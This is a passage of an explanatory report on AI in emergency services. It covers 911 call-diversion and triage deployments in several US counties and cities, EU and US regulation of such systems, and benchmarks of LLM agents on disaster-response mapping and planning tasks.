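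San Diego County's system mainly routes calls. Jeff Hebert, the sheriff's communications coordinator, said it considers a caller's whole statement instead of listening for keywords (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff’s department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). In its first week, the system kept almost 20 percent of non-emergency calls away from 911 dispatchers. Callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds on one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. That comparison is weak because call volume or staffing may have differed between the two days.

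Some systems of this kind work by simple matching. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a document on the federal 911.gov website, describes how one public safety answering point (PSAP), or 911 call centre, set up such a system. For about 30 days the centre collected callers' reasons for ringing the non-emergency line. It then wrote a workflow for each common reason, with a list of phrases for each. The software compares a new caller's words with those lists and, if it finds a match, offers to text the caller a link to the relevant information. If the caller accepts, the call ends. Callers can opt out at several points and join the queue for a call-taker.

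The danger in such a design is that it may confuse similarly worded requests. For example, a caller who says "I need an accident report" wants a document, but one who says "I need to report an accident" may want a police officer.

Craighead County's agent made a mistake of this sort, although nobody has published the technical cause. The police in Jonesboro, Arkansas, announced a two-day test of an automated call-taker on September 1, 2026. It is called Lezle, after a dispatcher who died in 2023. According to Jonesboro Right Now, it asks for the caller's name and phone number, then asks questions to decide what should happen next. It can transfer the caller to another office, text a link or form, or log the case so that an officer can go out. The police said that dispatchers would monitor it at all times and could take over any call immediately.

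Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* relays a report on the results that the local broadcaster K8 News made after almost two months. Lezle had taken close to 5,000 calls and finished more than half of them without a dispatcher, cutting the dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56 percent over 30 days. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, described the 70 hours of work saved as substantial. If these figures all cover the same period, Lezle saved about a minute and a half for each call it finished.

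Summers also said that, at first, Lezle told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, even though the county sends an officer to every crash. Taylor does not report how many callers got this instruction or what happened to them. Such a call would have improved the headline figure because it ended without a dispatcher, so an agency that measures only the calls its staff no longer take would count this mistake as a success.

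The safeguards did not stop the wrong instruction in time. If dispatchers were monitoring every call, as the police had promised, they either missed it or stepped in after Lezle had given it. Trigger words would not have helped much either, because a driver who says someone has hit her car may not use "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", the words that send a caller straight to a dispatcher. KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) also describes the trigger words, which suggests that the county considers them one of its main protections. Lezle can also transfer a caller whose answers indicate an urgent case, but that relies on the same judgement that failed here.

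### Repeat calls in New Orleans

New Orleans uses AI on its 911 line, where a single rush-hour crash could bring hundreds of calls and push other emergencies back in the queue. The Orleans Parish Communication District (2023), which runs the service, announced that it would be the first to use a call-triage tool from Carbyne, an emergency-call software company, and planned to start in the last quarter of that year.

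The tool speaks to a caller only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the centre has already logged. According to the agency's press release, quoted in The Blaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026), the software tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the known incident. Any answer other than yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the software tells them that 911 knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they are involved or have more information. The system still logs and records the call.

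This system is closer to a fixed workflow than to an open agent, which makes its risks easier to find. For example, if a second car hits the end of the traffic jam, 150 metres behind the first crash, a witness who saw only the second collision may honestly answer yes and hang up. The default to a person doesn't protect this witness, because it relies on callers knowing that their emergency is different.

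Much of the public argument about New Orleans rested on a wrong report. On August 6, 2026, the Shreveport Times published an article headlined "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". Karl Fasold, the agency's director, called it highly inaccurate in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*. He wrote that the tool handles no other category of 911 call and will not do so until the agency can ensure that it works. The newspaper admitted that the story had not met its standards and published a corrected version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), which gives the same two conditions.

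Accounts of the results conflict. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* gives the agency's figure, that the tool handles between 15 and 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash. Carbyne's customer case study, *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls*, gives an expected number of six. The agency may be counting every call the software answers and the company only those it finishes, or they may have measured different periods. Carbyne also reports more than 3,500 events in 90 days and an average of more than 40 a day, but 3,500 events over 90 days is about 39 a day.

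Jay Vise, the agency's spokesman, said that staff audited every call in the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly". A full audit is a stronger check than most of these services have described, but IBTimes UK notes that the agency did not define "properly". If the auditors only checked that callers who said yes heard the right message, they would also have marked the call from the witness to the second crash as properly processed. To find that mistake, they would have to compare each call with what crews later found on the street.

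### Seattle's prompts on medical calls

Since December 2023, a system from the Danish company Corti has processed the live audio of all 911 medical calls in Seattle, without speaking to callers. When it classifies a call as suitable for a nurse-staffed advice line in Texas, it shows the dispatcher a message, and the dispatcher decides whether to transfer the patient. The Fire Department says dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring the message. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the system after it had been in use for more than two years without the department telling callers or the public.

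A wrong prompt could help send a patient to the nurse line, where the city's normal requirement that ambulances arrive quickly does not apply and patients may wait hours for one. In 2022 Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours after a transfer to the line, never received care and died in her apartment. Her estate is suing. She died before the live prompts began, so her death is not evidence that the AI failed.

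There is little evidence that the prompts work. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the technology in a Corti news release with a 50 percent rise in transfers to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32 percent. Neither figure measures whether the additional patients belonged there. Sayre had also hoped dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened. He nevertheless considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. The city does not track how long nurse-line patients wait for ambulances, and the department has no figures it can share on whether AI improves outcomes. A harmful transfer could therefore go unnoticed unless the patient or a relative complained.

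In 2019 a Seattle city technology officer warned the Fire Department in a memo that AI on medical calls could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions, and she recommended that the department plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a Seattle Times story by Beekman, reports that little came of her recommendations. Her memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), and experts have now called on the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

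The worry about accents is that the software may mishear a caller who says her chest is tight, and so treat the call as minor. No published evidence shows whether this happens in Seattle. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reported that in September 2026 officials were considering whether to track ambulance waits. Such records would be a first step towards finding wrong transfers.

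### Transcripts and notes

Other systems record information for staff. Snohomish County's Cora logs notes and addresses during 911 calls, ticks off the information the dispatcher has collected, and shows guidance that staff would otherwise look up in a binder. A wrong tick could do harm. If Cora marks the address as confirmed when the caller has named only the street, a busy dispatcher may not ask for the full address.

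Seattle is testing an LLM for medical note-taking in a separate project with Corti. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the procedure. An emergency medical technician (EMT) treats a patient and takes notes by hand as usual, while an app on a city phone transcribes the conversation. The EMT corrects the transcript. An LLM then extracts medical facts into a template, with links back to the transcript, and the EMT checks those facts before copying the text by hand into the medical record. The app has no direct connection to the record, and the handwritten notes remain the authoritative source.

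This arrangement gives the LLM almost no authority. It also means a lot of work for the crew, who have to write notes, correct a transcript, check a template and paste the result, though the tool is meant partly to save time. Some will be tempted to skip a step on a busy night. The department can't edit an emergency record once it is in the system, so a mistake that gets through will stay there, although a patient can later ask a doctor to correct their own file.

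According to the assessment, crews are to tell patients that none of their information will be stored outside the place where the official medical record is kept. But the same document states that Corti's cloud stores and processes the data, then deletes it. A patient who consents based on what the crew says has therefore been misinformed about where their data will be stored.

Seattle has thus published a detailed assessment of note-taking but none of the live prompts, which can influence whether a patient gets an ambulance.

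### The European Union's rules

Corti's technology has a longer history in Denmark. Beekman reports that Danish research found it could detect cardiac arrest in emergency calls faster than human dispatchers, but with more false alarms. That result does not carry over to Seattle, because a false prompt for the nurse line can keep an ambulance from someone who needs one, whereas a false alarm for cardiac arrest sends unneeded help. The ResQConnect platform for Sri Lanka is further from live use.

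The European Union regulates such systems by their use. Annex III of its AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, and one entry covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. The entry applies whether or not the system contains an LLM. If used in the EU, Seattle's prompts and the New Orleans tool would probably fall under it.

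A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. Carbyne might argue this for a tool that asks a single question, but the argument looks weak because the answer affects whether a caller speaks to a person.

The entry does not cover much of emergency management. An agent that maps a flood neither classifies calls nor dispatches crews, so these duties would probably not apply to it, even if a commander relied on its map to choose which street to evacuate. They would apply to an agent that used the same map to assign ambulances.

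For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The Act also places duties on the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and deployers must tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Seattle would have struggled to meet these last two requirements, since it did not act on the 2019 warning or inform callers.

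None of these duties applies to emergency-call systems yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Older systems may have longer, because the Act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply. A European emergency service that buys a call-triage agent today can therefore operate it for more than a year before the high-risk duties begin, though data-protection law and national rules apply in the meantime.

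### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI used in safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. They must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

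FEMA would have to follow these rules if it used an agent to decide where to send federal rescue teams. Craighead County, New Orleans and Seattle do not have to, because counties and cities run most 911 centres. They could still use the memorandum as a checklist. By that measure, New Orleans can point to an audit and a narrow scope, but Seattle can't show the public any evidence of how its live prompts perform.

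State law is patchy. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. A similar rule in Louisiana would resolve one complaint about the New Orleans tool, which does not explicitly tell callers they are speaking to a machine. Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, who run a centre on community-engaged AI at Tulane University, told IBTimes UK that neither the city nor the country had a policy specifically for AI in emergency response.

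Older laws fill part of the gap. Seattle's note-taking pilot must comply with the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, and with Washington State's law on medical records. Both laws protect the confidentiality of what a patient says, but neither requires anyone to show that an AI's recommendation is medically sound. Seattle's surveillance ordinance also requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the city has not reviewed the 911 prompts under it. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the department could avoid such a review.

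Federal guidance for 911 centres does little to set a standard. The 911.gov account of call diversion usefully describes opt-outs, but it covers only one centre's experience. The *AI and NG 9-1-1 Fact Sheet* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, relies on praise from an unnamed 911 director. In April 2024 that director's system received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker. The director calls this share, 30.31 percent, an improvement in operational efficiency, but a few lines earlier puts the efficiency gain at 7 to 10 percent. Neither figure measures how many of the 2,920 callers got the right answer.

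The 15-second answering standard doesn't measure this either. If a centre counted an AI greeting as an answer, it could meet that standard while callers were still waiting for a person.

### Who is responsible for a decision

Who is legally responsible for a decision depends on the country's liability law and on the agency's contract with its vendor. The deployments differ in how clearly anyone has accepted that responsibility.

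Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief in Seattle, said that the dispatcher keeps "the ultimate authority", and Corti said that its role is to support trained staff. The dispatcher does make the transfer, but did not buy the system or choose which calls should trigger a prompt. Without figures on how often prompts are wrong, the dispatcher also has no sound basis for deciding how far to trust one. The European approach seems fairer here because it gives the provider and the deployer their own duties, so the human operator does not take all the blame.

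The agency made the real decision when it approved a distance of 200 metres and a single question, because no dispatcher decides anything when a New Orleans caller says yes and hangs up. The agency's leadership should therefore be responsible for a missed second crash. Fasold's promise not to extend the tool until the agency can ensure that it works is consistent with that view.

In Craighead County, dispatchers report errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. These fixes help later callers but not people who have already reported a crash and received a link to a form. The county should be able to find those people because Lezle asks for a name and phone number at the start of each call, but someone with access to the call records and the authority to send an officer has to decide to look.

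## How well do agents perform disaster-response tasks?

On three benchmarks from May and June 2026, the best general-purpose LLMs scored between 54 and 73 percent on disaster tasks. They did well on short tasks and much worse on long ones, and they often finished a job with a wrong answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers, so it can measure how often the output is right, a figure most of the live services have not published.

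### Full tasks on past disasters

*Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the Disaster Operational Response Agent benchmark (DORA), which has 515 tasks from 45 real disasters of ten types, including earthquakes, floods and wildfires. The agent receives a question and a list of data files, such as satellite images and road maps, and can use 108 tools. In one task, the agent has to identify the intact buildings within 100 metres of a lava flow. It must map the lava and the buildings separately, convert both maps to outlines, draw a 100-metre band around the lava and find the buildings inside it.

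Experts wrote each question and its gold trajectory, the reference sequence of tool calls for answering it. The trajectories contain 3,500 calls in total. The tasks fall into five groups: assessing damage, working out spatial relations between objects, planning operations such as routes and truck trips, tracking a disaster over several dates, and writing a report. On average, damage assessments take 3.4 calls and reports take 12.

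The scoring rules are fixed. A number counts as right if it is within 20 percent of the reference, a point if it is within 20 pixels, and an outline if its overlap with the reference is at least half of the total area the two cover. These rules are generous by operational standards. In the example of the flooded night, an agent that counted 31 residents at Alder House instead of 38 would get full credit. So would an agent that mapped exactly half of a flood and nothing outside it. Answers with several parts can earn partial credit, so a score of 50 percent does not mean that half of the tasks were entirely right.

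Wang, Xuan and colleagues tested 13 LLMs in the same ReAct loop. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored highest, at 53.74 percent, followed by Qwen3.5-397B, MiMo-V2-Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, all above 51 percent. MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Step-3.5-Flash scored between 46 and 49 percent. GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller Qwen model scored lower, with the Qwen model at 24.01 percent. Without tools, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored only 18.55 percent.

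The gold trajectory scores only 80.48 percent because it uses the same image-recognition tools as the agents, and those tools make mistakes. The reference answers come from maps that people drew by hand. The gold score shows what an expert's decisions achieve with imperfect tools. By this measure, the tools account for about 20 of the points the best agent lost, and its own decisions account for about 27.

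Whether better tools or a better LLM would help more depends on the task group. On spatial relations, the gold trajectory reaches only 63.19 percent and the best agents 53.40, so better image recognition would help more than a better LLM. On reports, the gold trajectory reaches 93.50 percent and the best agent 49.17, so a stronger LLM could close much of the gap with no change to the tools.

### Plans that nobody runs

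*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests planning alone. Each of its 233 tasks states a goal in ordinary language, and the model has to write a plan from descriptions of 26 tools. The test does not run the plan. Many of the tools are similar. For example, one detects objects in fog and another in low light. Thirty-five tasks need a single tool, 166 need a chain of tools and 32 need a plan with branches. The plans average about two and a half steps, and the longest have nine.

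A plan counts as correct only if it is an exact match for the reference plan:

EM(P̂, P) = 1 if T̂ = T and ŝₜ = sₜ for every step t; otherwise 0

P is the reference plan with T steps, and P̂ is the model's plan with T̂ steps. Two steps are equal if they name the same tool, the same inputs and outputs, and the same links to earlier steps. A nine-step plan with one wrong link therefore scores zero. The rule assumes that each task has only one right plan. Experts reviewed every task twice to ensure this, but if they overlooked a valid alternative, a model that found it would also score zero.

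Chen, Yin and colleagues tested 14 models with five planning methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with Tree of Thoughts did best, at 73.39 percent, or 171 tasks. GPT-5.4 reached 65.67 percent at best. The other models were DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen models, Gemma 4 31B, two Llama models and three small Ministral models. A simple program that followed the shortest path through the permitted connections between tools chose tools with 51 percent accuracy but got no plan completely right.

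Twelve of the 14 models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before the plan, a method called chain of thought. But DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 57.94 to 36.05 percent, and the share of its failures that began with a wrong parameter rose from 32.7 to 76.5 percent. Chen, Yin and colleagues attribute this to what they call instruction clash, in which free-form reasoning disrupts the strictly formatted plan that the model must produce in the same output. They report that a further test, in which the model provider's software enforced the format, confirmed this explanation.

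Search had a similarly mixed effect. Monte Carlo tree search, with the model scoring its own plans, raised GPT-5.4's score from 54.08 to 65.67 percent but cut the smallest Ministral model's from 10.30 to 3.86 percent, probably because a model that plans poorly also scores plans poorly. A planning method that works with one LLM may not work after an emergency service switches to a cheaper one.

### Why the agents fail

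To find out how much of the difficulty comes from choosing tools, Wang, Xuan and colleagues gave three DORA agents the correct order of tools and left them to fill in the arguments. The agents then followed the gold trajectory for 26 to 29 percentage points more of its length before first departing from it, but their final accuracy rose by only 1.1 to 4.4 points. Most of their remaining mistakes must therefore lie outside tool choice, mainly in the arguments. The test did not completely remove errors in tool choice, though, because the agents still left out 17 to 20 percent of the gold tools.

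An analysis of DORA failures gives a more detailed picture.

| What went wrong | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| A tool received the wrong earlier map | 38.5 |
| The agent used a damage code that was no longer valid | 14.3 |
| The agent left out a spatial step, such as drawing a band around an object | 12.8 |
| The agent treated image data as outlines | 9.1 |
| The agent chose the wrong level of damage | 6.0 |
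| The agent chose the wrong sensor or pixel size | 5.7 |
| The agent used a tool for the wrong hazard | 3.5 |
| The agent confused length with area | 1.5 |
| Unclassified | 8.6 |

In one example of the most common failure, an agent has to count the hospitals in the zone of severe damage. It maps all the damage and extracts the severe areas into a second map, but then gives the counting tool the first map. Every tool runs without an error message, and the answer is plausible but too high.

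Agents can also use invalid damage codes. A damage map may mark its classes as 1, 2 and 3, but some tools reduce the map to two values, 0 for "no" and 255 for "yes". An agent that still searches the new map for class 3 will find nothing, and it may conclude that no building suffered severe damage.

DisasterBench uses a method called First-Point-of-Failure to find where a plan first goes wrong. The method compares the model's plan with the reference plan step by step, stops at the first difference and classifies it. If a four-step plan uses the urban anomaly detector in step 2 instead of the forest one, and this makes steps 3 and 4 wrong as well, the method records one wrong tool rather than three errors. This prevents a single early mistake from dominating the statistics, but it also misses any independent mistake later in the plan.

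The 70 combinations of model and method produced 8,523 failed plans, more than half of all attempts. Under four of the five methods, the first mistake was a wrong tool in 50 to 58 percent of failures and a wrong parameter or link in another 29 to 35 percent. Most of the rest contained unnecessary steps. Formatting alone was almost never the first mistake.

This seems to contradict DORA, where knowing the right tools helped so little. The difference is partly due to how errors are counted. A step with the wrong tool can't have the right parameters for the right tool, so mixed errors tend to be counted as tool errors under First-Point-of-Failure. DisasterBench also has many near-identical tools and no real data, while a DORA agent has to keep track of a growing number of files. Even in DisasterBench, choosing the right tools was not enough. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the plan directly, it chose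 all the right tools on 60.94 percent of tasks but got the whole plan right on only 38.63 percent.

A reviewer at an emergency service who reads only the agent's list of steps will miss many of the errors. "Map the damage, extract the severe areas, count the hospitals" looks right even if the agent counted hospitals on the wrong map.

### Harder data and longer tasks

DORA scores depend heavily on the kind of data a task involves. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

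| Data in the task | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary optical images only | 59.22 |
| Optical images, surface height and temperature | 53.44 |
| Optical and radar images | 34.09 |
| Optical images and map layers such as roads | 27.91 |
| Multispectral images, elevation and slope | 17.27 |

The weak results are in areas that matter in an emergency, since responders need radar to map a flood under cloud and a road layer to plan an evacuation route. However, tasks with roads also involve harder questions than tasks with a single image, so the extra data may account for only part of the drop. On the tasks with slopes, seven of the 13 models had the same score, 17.27 percent, possibly because they all solved the same easy parts and failed on the rest.

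*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed twelve benchmarks for agents that work with maps and satellite data, including DORA. It extracted the gap between DORA's gold trajectory and the best of five agents, sorted by task length.

| Tool calls in the gold trajectory | Tasks | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 |
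| 6–7 | 92 | 19 |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 |

The gold trajectory scores higher on long tasks than on short ones, so the tools don't explain why long tasks are harder for agents. Length explains only part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored highest, at 60.40 percent, on tasks that track a disaster over several dates, which are long but repeat the same few steps for each date. It scored 45.31 percent on reports, which combine many different tools. A long job of repeated steps may therefore be a safer first assignment for an agent than a shorter, more varied one.

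Success also falls on other benchmarks as tasks require more steps or tools. In DisasterBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on one-step plans but got only 53 to 61 percent of four-step plans right, depending on the method. Angelidis and colleagues found that on an older benchmark, GeoLLM-Engine, success fell from 100 percent with one tool to between about 32 and 70 percent with ten. On Earth-Bench, GPT-5 correctly answered 81 to 90 percent of the questions that took three or four tool calls and none of the three that took 19, though three questions are weak evidence.

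The example of the flooded night took seven steps, which is in the middle of the range for DORA's tasks. Overlaying the flood map on the roads was the step most like the categories in which agents did poorly.

### Completed runs and correct answers

An agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that it did the job correctly. The clearest figures in the review by Angelidis and colleagues come from Geo-OLM (Stamoulis and Marculescu, 2025), which ran several agent frameworks on the same 2,000 requests. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

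| Framework | Tasks completed (%) | Tool calls correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GeoLLM-Squad | 96.2 | 85.3 |
| Geo-OLM | 95.1 | 86.0 |
| GeoLLM-Engine | 82.6 | 74.1 |
| Magentic | 79.7 | 25.4 |
| GeoLLM-QA | 62.3 | 52.5 |
| Chameleon | 55.1 | 21.9 |

Agents can complete tasks despite making many incorrect tool calls, so an emergency manager can't judge them by completion rate alone. Magentic completed four tasks in five, but only a quarter of its tool calls were correct. In a case study of 120 questions about an earthquake in Turkey, every agent that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini completed every task, but their share of correct tool calls ranged from 58.4 to 95.9 percent.

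Completion applies to whole tasks and correctness to individual tool calls, so the gap between the two columns is not an error rate. A call counts as correct only if it has the right parameters and comes in the expected order. An agent may also reach the right answer through steps that are not in the reference trajectory. For Geo-OLM, an LLM wrote the reference trajectories, and people checked only some of them.

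*GeoDisaster*, the June 2026 work that replaced free-form instructions with typed contracts, tests agents on 2,921 tasks. These cover deforestation, several hazards such as wildfire and drought, building damage, flood-safe routes and radar maps of floods. The agents have 18 tools, and a task takes five tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 got 61.99 percent of the answers right but matched the reference tools on only 20.93 percent of tasks. *GeoDisaster* concludes that correct answers often arise despite invalid tool use, but some of those runs may have used valid tools that differed from the reference ones.

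The same benchmark tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, o4-mini and five small open models. GPT-5 scored 60.48 percent on answers and GPT-4o scored 60.19 percent, while the small open models got almost nothing right. A team of agents built on one of these small models, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 22.93 percent without training and 90.11 percent after training on the benchmark's training tasks. A small model can thus learn a narrow set of tasks very well. But the training and test tasks come from the same 43 question types, so the result does not show how the team would handle a new type of question.

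There are two further reasons to treat these figures carefully. GPT-5.5 scored every model, including itself. Its own tool scores are also exact fractions of 43, such as 9 out of 43, and do not fit the test set's 292 tasks, so it may have been tested on far fewer tasks than some of the other models.

Letting an agent retry failed tasks can produce more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Angelidis and colleagues report that on UnivEARTH, a set of yes-or-no questions about satellite data, two rounds of self-correction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's right answers from 40.0 to 64.5 percent and its wrong answers from 15.7 to 26.0 percent. The retries mostly produced answers where there had been none, and about three in ten of the new answers were wrong. A duty officer would phone someone about a missing answer but might act on a wrong one.

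*GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of specialist agents for disaster maps and a benchmark of 40 tasks from 17 disaster records. When GPT-4o filled every role, 93.8 percent of runs ended without an unrepaired software error, but the answers scored 0.680 out of 1 for accuracy and completeness. Replacing only the planner with GPT-5.1 raised that score to 0.885. This is consistent with DORA's finding about tool order, because *GeoFaham*'s planner also identifies which disaster, area and dates the question is about.

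The same system beat three general coding agents, Codex and OpenCode with GPT-5.1 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 0.940 overall and 0.897 on task outcome alone, while Codex, which came second overall, scored 0.879 and 0.794. Both systems wrote about equally good code. The specialist team's advantage came from making fewer mistakes than the general agents in choosing data and keeping to the right place and time. An LLM, GPT-5.2, gave all of these scores, and the researchers who built the winning system also wrote the test.

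### Crews and costs for wildfires

In *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had LLMs predict two figures that an incident commander could use directly, the number of people needed each day to respond to a wildfire and the daily cost. They used 14 large California fires from 2020, nine as historical data and five, including the August Complex and El Dorado fires, as test cases.

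The software groups the hot spots that satellites detect into clusters and draws an outline around each. It looks up the population, terrain, weather and nearest fire stations, and writes the results as a short text with units. The LLM receives this text along with figures from similar days in earlier fires. From the second day on, it also receives its own previous estimate. Because the LLM does not choose what to look up, the system is closer to a fixed workflow than to an open agent.

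Two error measures compare each prediction ŷᵢ with the recorded value yᵢ over the N days of a fire:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Suppose one model is wrong by 100 people on each of four days, and another is right on three days and wrong by 400 on the fourth. Both have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 100, but the first has a root mean square error (RMSE) of 100 and the second has one of 200, because squaring gives large errors more weight. This difference would matter to a commander because being 400 people short on one day could mean losing a town.

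Chen, Li and colleagues compared LLMs with two simple baselines. The LLMs were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with no extra training. The physical baseline estimates flame length from the heat that satellites measure, multiplies the resulting danger class by the fire's perimeter, and scales the product to estimate crews and costs. The other baseline is an LSTM, a small neural network for sequences, which makes next-day predictions from recent fire activity and weather. They report that an LLM had the lowest error in every comparison.

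This is weaker support for LLMs than it sounds. About ten LLMs were compared with two baselines, and different LLMs did best on different fires. A fire service has to choose its model before the fire starts, so it would not get the best result on every fire. The LSTM was trained on only nine fires, while the LLMs, released in 2024 and 2025, may have been trained on text about the 2020 fires. Neither baseline repeats the previous day's staffing, a rule that could be hard to beat when crews stay at a fire for weeks.

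The recorded values are also an odd target for prediction because they are the number of people commanders assigned, which depended on how many were available. If a fire was short of crews in 2020, a perfect prediction would reproduce the shortage.

### Rankings and newer models

Many of the differences between LLMs in these tables are too small to help a service choose one. The top six models on DORA lie within 2.6 percentage points of each other, and each ran once. Of the twelve benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, only GeoNatureAgent repeated its runs, testing nine models three times each on 93 environmental tasks. The reported spread averaged ±2.4 points and reached ±4.3 for one model. Two of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were smaller than the spread. DORA has more tasks, which should make its scores steadier, but without repeated runs nobody can tell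 whether Gemini 3.0 Flash is better than Gemma 4 31B.

The harness can matter more than these differences. Wang, Xuan and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 31B with a method that writes a full plan first and then carries it out. Its score rose from 51.17 to 54.41 percent, above that of every model in the main table, but the time per task rose from 80 to 179 seconds. The score fell to 44.26 percent with a method that plans without seeing any intermediate results. A buyer therefore needs scores for the whole product, including its harness and tools.

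The scores are also out of date. DORA and DisasterBench tested models available by spring 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. *GeoFaham* does not update the scores, because it used different tasks and its models were no newer than DORA's. The October review uses DORA's original figures from May. The 54 and 73 percent therefore apply to the models and harnesses tested, and a current model may do considerably better.

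Better models will not remove all of the difficulty, however. An LLM that made every decision as well as DORA's experts would still score about 80 percent with the present image-recognition tools, unless it detected the tools' mistakes and worked around them. *GeoDisaster* also suggests that newer models improve unevenly. GPT-5.5 was far better than GPT-4o at matching the reference tools, but scored less than two points higher on answers.

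### From a test to a live emergency

These tests leave out much of the early work in an emergency. DORA gives its agent a list of files that contain what it needs, whereas the agent in the flooded-night example first had to find out whether a recent image existed. Nine of the twelve benchmarks in the review, including DORA, also give no credit for declining to answer a question, so an agent loses nothing by guessing.

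The scores don't weight mistakes by their consequences. An agent that misses one care home in a set of ten loses a small part of the score for one answer, and a harmless error in a chart title might lower the score as much or more under exact matching. In a flood, missing that care home could leave everyone in it behind. An emergency service would have to set its own weights, because only it knows which streets have one exit and which homes have residents who can't walk.

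The main scores don't measure speed either. Three minutes for a task is fast compared with a human analyst, but too long for a 911 caller to wait. The tests also use past disasters, so conditions don't change while the agent works. The water in a DORA image doesn't move, but in a live incident the map may be wrong by the time the agent has drawn it.

The scores may also be higher if the LLMs' training data covered the same disasters. Much of DORA's imagery comes from public collections, some of which date from 2019. Wang, Xuan and colleagues kept the test images out of the training of their image-recognition tools, but they could not control what the LLMs' training data contained about those disasters.

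An agent's accuracy alone also doesn't predict how well an agency will do with it. A wrong flood map gets the same mark whether an analyst corrects it in ten seconds or it sends a crew into deep water. Telling these cases apart requires watching analysts use the agent during real or replayed emergencies. Angelidis and colleagues found no published study that had tested an agent on replays of archived emergencies or run one silently beside analysts during a live emergency.

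## How does one mistake spread through an agent's work?

Error propagation may partly explain why DORA's agents did so much worse on long tasks, which have more steps that can build on an early error. Benchmark scores can't settle whether it does, and DisasterBench's First-Point-of-Failure method only identifies where a plan first goes wrong. Full records of failed runs provide better evidence, as do experiments in which researchers deliberately introduced an error and traced its effects.

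### One wrong map

In the earlier example of the flooded night, flood map F-118 could be wrong from the start. Radar has difficulty detecting water between buildings, so the map might leave out a flooded estate beside Station Road.

None of the later steps produces an error message. The overlay in step 3 leaves Station Road open. The search in step 4 measures Birch Court as 260 metres from the mapped water and leaves it off the list, although the water in the estate is 90 metres away. Step 5 then routes Mill Lodge's residents along Station Road, step 6 gives Birch Court no vehicle, and the draft alert in step 7 looks as complete as it would with a correct map.

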